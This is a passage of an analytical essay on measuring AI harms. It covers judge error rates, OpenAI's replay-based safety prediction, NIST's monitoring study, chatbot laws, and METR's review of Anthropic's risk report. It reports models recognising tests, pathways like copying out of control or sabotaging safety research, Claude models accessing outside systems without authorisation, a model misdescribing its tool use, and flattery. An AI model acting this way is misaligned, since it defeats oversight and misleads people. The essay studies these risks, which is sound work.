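Here that gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1 percent. In practice, evaluators have to estimate both error rates from conversations that people have labelled, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. When the problem is rare, small errors in those estimates can change the result greatly. If the real specificity is 98.9 percent and we assume 99, the corrected estimate rises to 0.21 percent, about twice the true rate. If it is 99.1 percent, the estimate falls below zero. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage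 point would take about 38,000 harmless conversations labelled by people. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak.

It takes less work to have people check a sample of the flagged conversations. If they read 1,000, they should find about 83 real cases, which implies roughly 900 among all the flags. Finding the cases the judge missed is much harder, because about one unflagged conversation in 9,900 contains a delusion.

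A judge that misses many defects can make a product look safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined AI agents that handle transactions and found that the judge caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. On one set of conversations, it flagged nothing. The study concludes that a flag rate near zero is weak evidence about the true defect rate.

OpenAI compares the problem of false alarms to screening for a rare disease, but its October announcement does not give its detection system's sensitivity or specificity. The 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania could therefore include many false alarms, and the system could also have missed many real cases. OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially. They are good enough to show that the problem deserves attention, but too uncertain to show that one chatbot is safer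 than another.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI now also tries to predict problems before it releases a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed the model's last reply, and had the new model write another. A language model then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among problems whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether the problem would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts.

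The method's estimates of the rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but one was far worse. It predicted that, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The actual figure was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the method was not clearly more accurate than assuming that nothing would change.

The researchers checked the predictions by running the same grader on real conversations after release. This tests whether the simulation resembles real use. It doesn't test whether the grader is right, since a grader that misses most flattery will miss it in both the simulated and the real conversations. OpenAI used the method in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) to predict that unacceptable mental health responses would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent, and cautioned that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

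If OpenAI had replayed conversations in April 2025 and graded the new replies for flattery, it would have had a good chance of noticing the change, because the fault was common and appeared in ordinary conversations. Replaying is less suited to detecting harm that builds up over weeks, because it generates only one new reply and can't show how the user would have responded.

### NIST's study of monitoring

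OpenAI developed many of these methods for its own products, and there are few common standards for them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST study published in March, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to identify what makes monitoring difficult. The workshops included staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. The study sorts monitoring into six categories, and the last column of the table applies each one to a chatbot.

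| Category | Question | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Medical answers become less accurate after an update |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Replies time out when many people are using it |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | It flatters users or encourages dependence |
| Security | Can it resist attacks and misuse? | Users trick it into helping with a crime |
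| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | It fails to show a warning that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | People spend less time with friends |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Participants asked how to monitor sycophancy. The study collects opinions and does not measure how common or serious each obstacle is, but the GPT-4o case provides evidence of several of them.

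One barrier to monitoring is the lack of reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, a severe problem for personal advice if even clinicians often disagree. Another is getting representative feedback, because participants expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys and mainly unhappy ones to reply. Other barriers include privacy, the cost of human reviewers, a shortage of experts, and the absence of trusted standards for what to measure.

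Participants also described a conflict between competition and oversight. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October 2025 that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Better monitoring of harm won't help much if a company rewards its staff for usage.

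### Who can see the evidence

OpenAI can study ChatGPT conversations directly, subject to its privacy rules. When another business builds a product on a developer's model, only that business may know what the product is for and who uses it. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers often don't know how people use their models unless these businesses share the information. Privacy promises to corporate customers can prevent that sharing.

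Outside researchers usually have to rely on public collections of conversations, logs that users donate, or their own test conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested how well public data works by replaying 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. An outsider could spot a large problem with that accuracy, but checking the estimates still required OpenAI's own records.

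Regulators can demand more information. The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions without first accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies with companion-style chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, how they test for and monitor harm to children. The European Commission can request documents from developers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluation if the documents are not enough. Officials get answers to the questions they ask through these powers, but not a continuous record of harm. A regulator could get more useful evidence by asking for the judge's error rates as well as the number of conversations it flagged.

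### Laws for companion chatbots

Some American states regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers AI systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. California's, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Both laws exclude ordinary customer service bots.

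These definitions still use the term "AI", but their scope depends mostly on what the product does for its user. The difference between "designed to" and "capable of" matters for ChatGPT because a developer could argue that it designed a general assistant, even if many people treat it as a friend. California's "capable of" wording is therefore more likely to cover such a product.

Both laws require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. New York also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that the chatbot is not human. California requires a similar reminder and a suggestion to take a break for users the operator knows are minors. Neither law limits flattery, so a chatbot that displays every reminder could still praise a dangerous plan.

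There is little evidence yet on whether these laws help. From July 2027, California's operators must file annual reports that include how many crisis referrals they made. A rise in that number could mean that more users are in distress, detection has improved, or the system is producing more false alarms. An operator using the judge in the example above would report 10,890 referrals when only 1,000 people needed one, and would still have missed 100 of those people.

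The effect of reminders would be easier to measure. An operator could randomly assign adults in New York to see a reminder every hour or every three hours, both of which would satisfy the law, and compare the groups' chatbot use and wellbeing after several months.

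## Frontier models: METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

OpenAI could withdraw the update that made its model flatter users because it still had the old version and most of the harm built up slowly. A model that helped someone spread a deadly virus might do its harm before anyone could withdraw it. When one failure could kill thousands of people, it is irresponsible to wait and measure the effects of deployment, and this is a serious objection to judging AI by what happens in use.

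Evaluators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, therefore look for evidence they can collect in advance. They test whether a model can do dangerous things and run trials to measure how much it helps people do them. They also examine the developer's written argument that the remaining risk is low. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its review of such an argument by Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

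### Tests that models outgrow

In a *dangerous capability test*, evaluators give a model a task that could help cause a disaster, such as finding a flaw in software, and record whether it succeeds. Failure is the most useful result, because a model that fails despite good tools and instructions probably can't do the harmful version either. If the model succeeds at every task, evaluators learn only that its limit is beyond the hardest one they tried.

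METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. In June, METR (2026) ran a newer model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

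For Mythos 5.1, released in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. It worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI R&D capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR can write harder tasks, but it has to pay experts to work through them to find out how hard they are, which can take three weeks for a single task.

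### Whether a model helps people do harm

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. An uplift study is a randomised trial much like the Oxford trial on medical advice, but the researchers hope to find that the model doesn't help. One group gets the model, the other gets only the internet, and both attempt a harmless stand-in for part of a dangerous project.

The research organisation Active Site published a large trial of this kind in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little biology experience attempted a series of laboratory tasks. About 5.2 percent of those who could use language models completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. The language model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

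Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. A trial of this size would more likely than not have failed to detect a doubling in people's chances of success. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025, and developers had released more capable ones before it was published. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company has strong biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials" (reply reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic's results may differ because newer models help more, or because its trials used different people and tasks.

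Uplift studies are therefore a good way to learn whether a particular model helps a particular kind of person, but they are a poor basis for lasting reassurance. They also can't measure what a model might do without being asked.

### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

A model is *misaligned* if it pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend. Researchers cannot use a control group to measure the risk this poses, so Anthropic explains why it thinks the risk is small and invites others to look for flaws in its reasoning. Its first attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk from its deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August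 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The rating covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including one available only to its staff. The report considers the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation misuses it and makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, such as the model deliberately doing poor safety research or copying itself out of the company's control, and argues that each is unlikely to end in catastrophe. Most steps in the argument combine several kinds of evidence, and the table lists the main ones.

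| Step in the argument | Main evidence | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models probably can't get round oversight in secret | Tests | Models hide their abilities better than testers realise |
| The misbehaviour that staff know about would do little harm | Records of use | Staff have found only the milder cases |
| A severe and general fault would probably have come to light | Tests and experience with earlier models | The newest model differs from earlier ones |
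| Staff would probably catch and stop a harmful attempt | Records and tests of monitoring | The monitoring has gaps |
| The eight pathways cover the important dangers | Judgement | Nobody has thought of the ninth |
| Deliberate sabotage of a model's training is unlikely | Judgement | An attacker has more skill or motive than expected |

These steps depend on one another. Finding no sign of secret misbehaviour is reassuring only if the monitoring would have detected it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1 percent if monitoring would reveal such a fault nine times out of ten, but only to about 7 percent if it would do so three times out of ten.

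### What METR concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's verdict on this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and its comments did not change the conclusions.

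METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk in July was low. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make models behave as intended. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

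A verdict that depends on models' limited capabilities goes out of date quickly, because each new model is likely to be more capable than the last, and METR already has trouble finding the limits of the current ones. Good monitoring, by contrast, might work for several generations of models. METR published its review 97 days after the date the report describes. By then it had evaluated Mythos 5.1, which the report does not cover.

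METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about the risk of AI automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. In a separate review of the risk of sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

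So the reviewers relied partly on evidence from deployment, which nobody was supposed to have to wait for. I would not call this a mistake by METR, since ignoring good evidence would have made the reviews worse.

But it is awkward for anyone who wants to settle the question before release.

### The examples the public could not read

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the August report. After reading them in the internal version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, on which much of the argument depends.

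Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them. But outsiders can't tell whether a redaction hides a technical detail or a weakness. A rule that reviewers may always state whether the hidden material made the risk look higher or lower would help. METR did so here, and its statement is probably the most useful thing the public learned about the monitoring.

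The public version also included unflattering disclosures. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A developer that feared punishment for every admission might have published less.

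### Searching the records

The evaluator Apollo Research (2026) warns that models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better in it than they otherwise would, so records of real use can reveal problems that tests miss. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

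Finding those facts is hard even for the company that holds the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a closed simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in another set of transcripts, which Anthropic had overlooked until staff came across it in August while gathering material for METR.

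Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search identified the same four cases as serious, with no others. This is only partly reassuring, because a search that missed half of all such cases would still find all four known ones about one time in 16, and a model reviewing transcripts from its own family may share that family's blind spots. The fourth case also suggests that outside review can improve the evidence before the reviewers read any of it, because someone has to collect it first.

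### A threshold of two

The August report also covers AI that speeds up AI research, which could make models more powerful faster than people learn to control them. Anthropic's threshold is twice the pace of progress before AI assistance. The public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2".

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

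No measurement of research speed is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2, so "less than two" was true of the estimate but not very informative. The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract had a similar weakness, because a great deal depended on which side of an unclear boundary the technology fell. An early warning can fairly easily allow for this imprecision. If the estimate is 1.9 and the plausible range runs from 1.5 to 2.4, the developer can take precautions because the top of the range has passed two. Precautions will sometimes start too early under this rule, but that does much less harm than starting them too late.

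### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026). The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave them company hardware and workspace. Under the terms Anthropic announced, it cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in a post, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes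 independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These terms are much better than a veto, but access doesn't guarantee useful evidence, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it were unsure what it showed.

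Evaluators would get better evidence from their access if they wrote down beforehand which findings would change their verdict, as the researchers in the Anna trial registered their design. For example, a judgment that monitoring is adequate means more if the evaluators have already said how many planted faults the monitoring must catch.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot be a real check however much information it sees. Some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit. METR is also small. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants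 METR.

METR's criticism of the August report is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. The complaint that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because METR could call Anthropic's argument inadequate but could not require Anthropic to improve it.

Cost is less of an obstacle here than with hiring tools or federal software, because there are few frontier developers. METR has already tried assessing the risks from AI agents inside four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In a later progress report, METR (2026) considers repeated assessments of a whole company more promising than judging one model at release.

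### California's law and the bills in Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires some of this disclosure. As passed in 2025, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The largest developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

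*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the problem SB 53 tries to solve as an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may allow serious harm. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions but requires them to produce evidence, which officials can check and lawmakers can use when writing later laws. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues think California still needs stronger evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries now want mandatory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. A good first step would be to study New York City's experience with hiring audits.

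SB 53 does not let the state block a release. Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government that power, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
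| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic has lobbied with its own draft, which leaked. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden a good deal of state law.

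### Approval before release

Requiring approval would make developers bear the burden when the evidence is poor. At present, a developer can publish an inadequate argument and keep its models in use. If it needed approval, it would have to improve the argument first, much as a medical device manufacturer has to produce evidence before selling a device. Voluntary promises are a weak substitute. Anthropic's policy used to commit it to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable, but the current version drops that unilateral commitment, according to a critic quoted by Mowshowitz. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Competition gives every developer a reason to want that flexibility, so a rule that binds all of them would do more than a promise by one.

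The main argument against requiring a regulator's approval is that the regulator would face the same gaps in the evidence as METR. If METR's hardest tasks could not establish the limits of Mythos 5, a new federal office would be unlikely to do better in its first years. It could refuse most models because nobody can prove them safe, or approve them on judgement and give more reassurance than the evidence supports. Delay would also make people who defend computer systems wait longer for models that find flaws, while developers in other countries might not wait at all. Releasing a model to a small number of vetted customers could supply some of the missing evidence from real use, at lower risk.

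Approval before release also comes too late for some of the dangers. It makes sense for weapons risks, because outsiders can't misuse a model until they have access to it, and the regulator can test specific abilities and the safeguards around them. But the harms in METR's review could begin inside the company before release. In July, Anthropic's most capable model was unreleased, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered it. A regulator concerned with misalignment or automated research would therefore also need the power to inspect and halt internal use.
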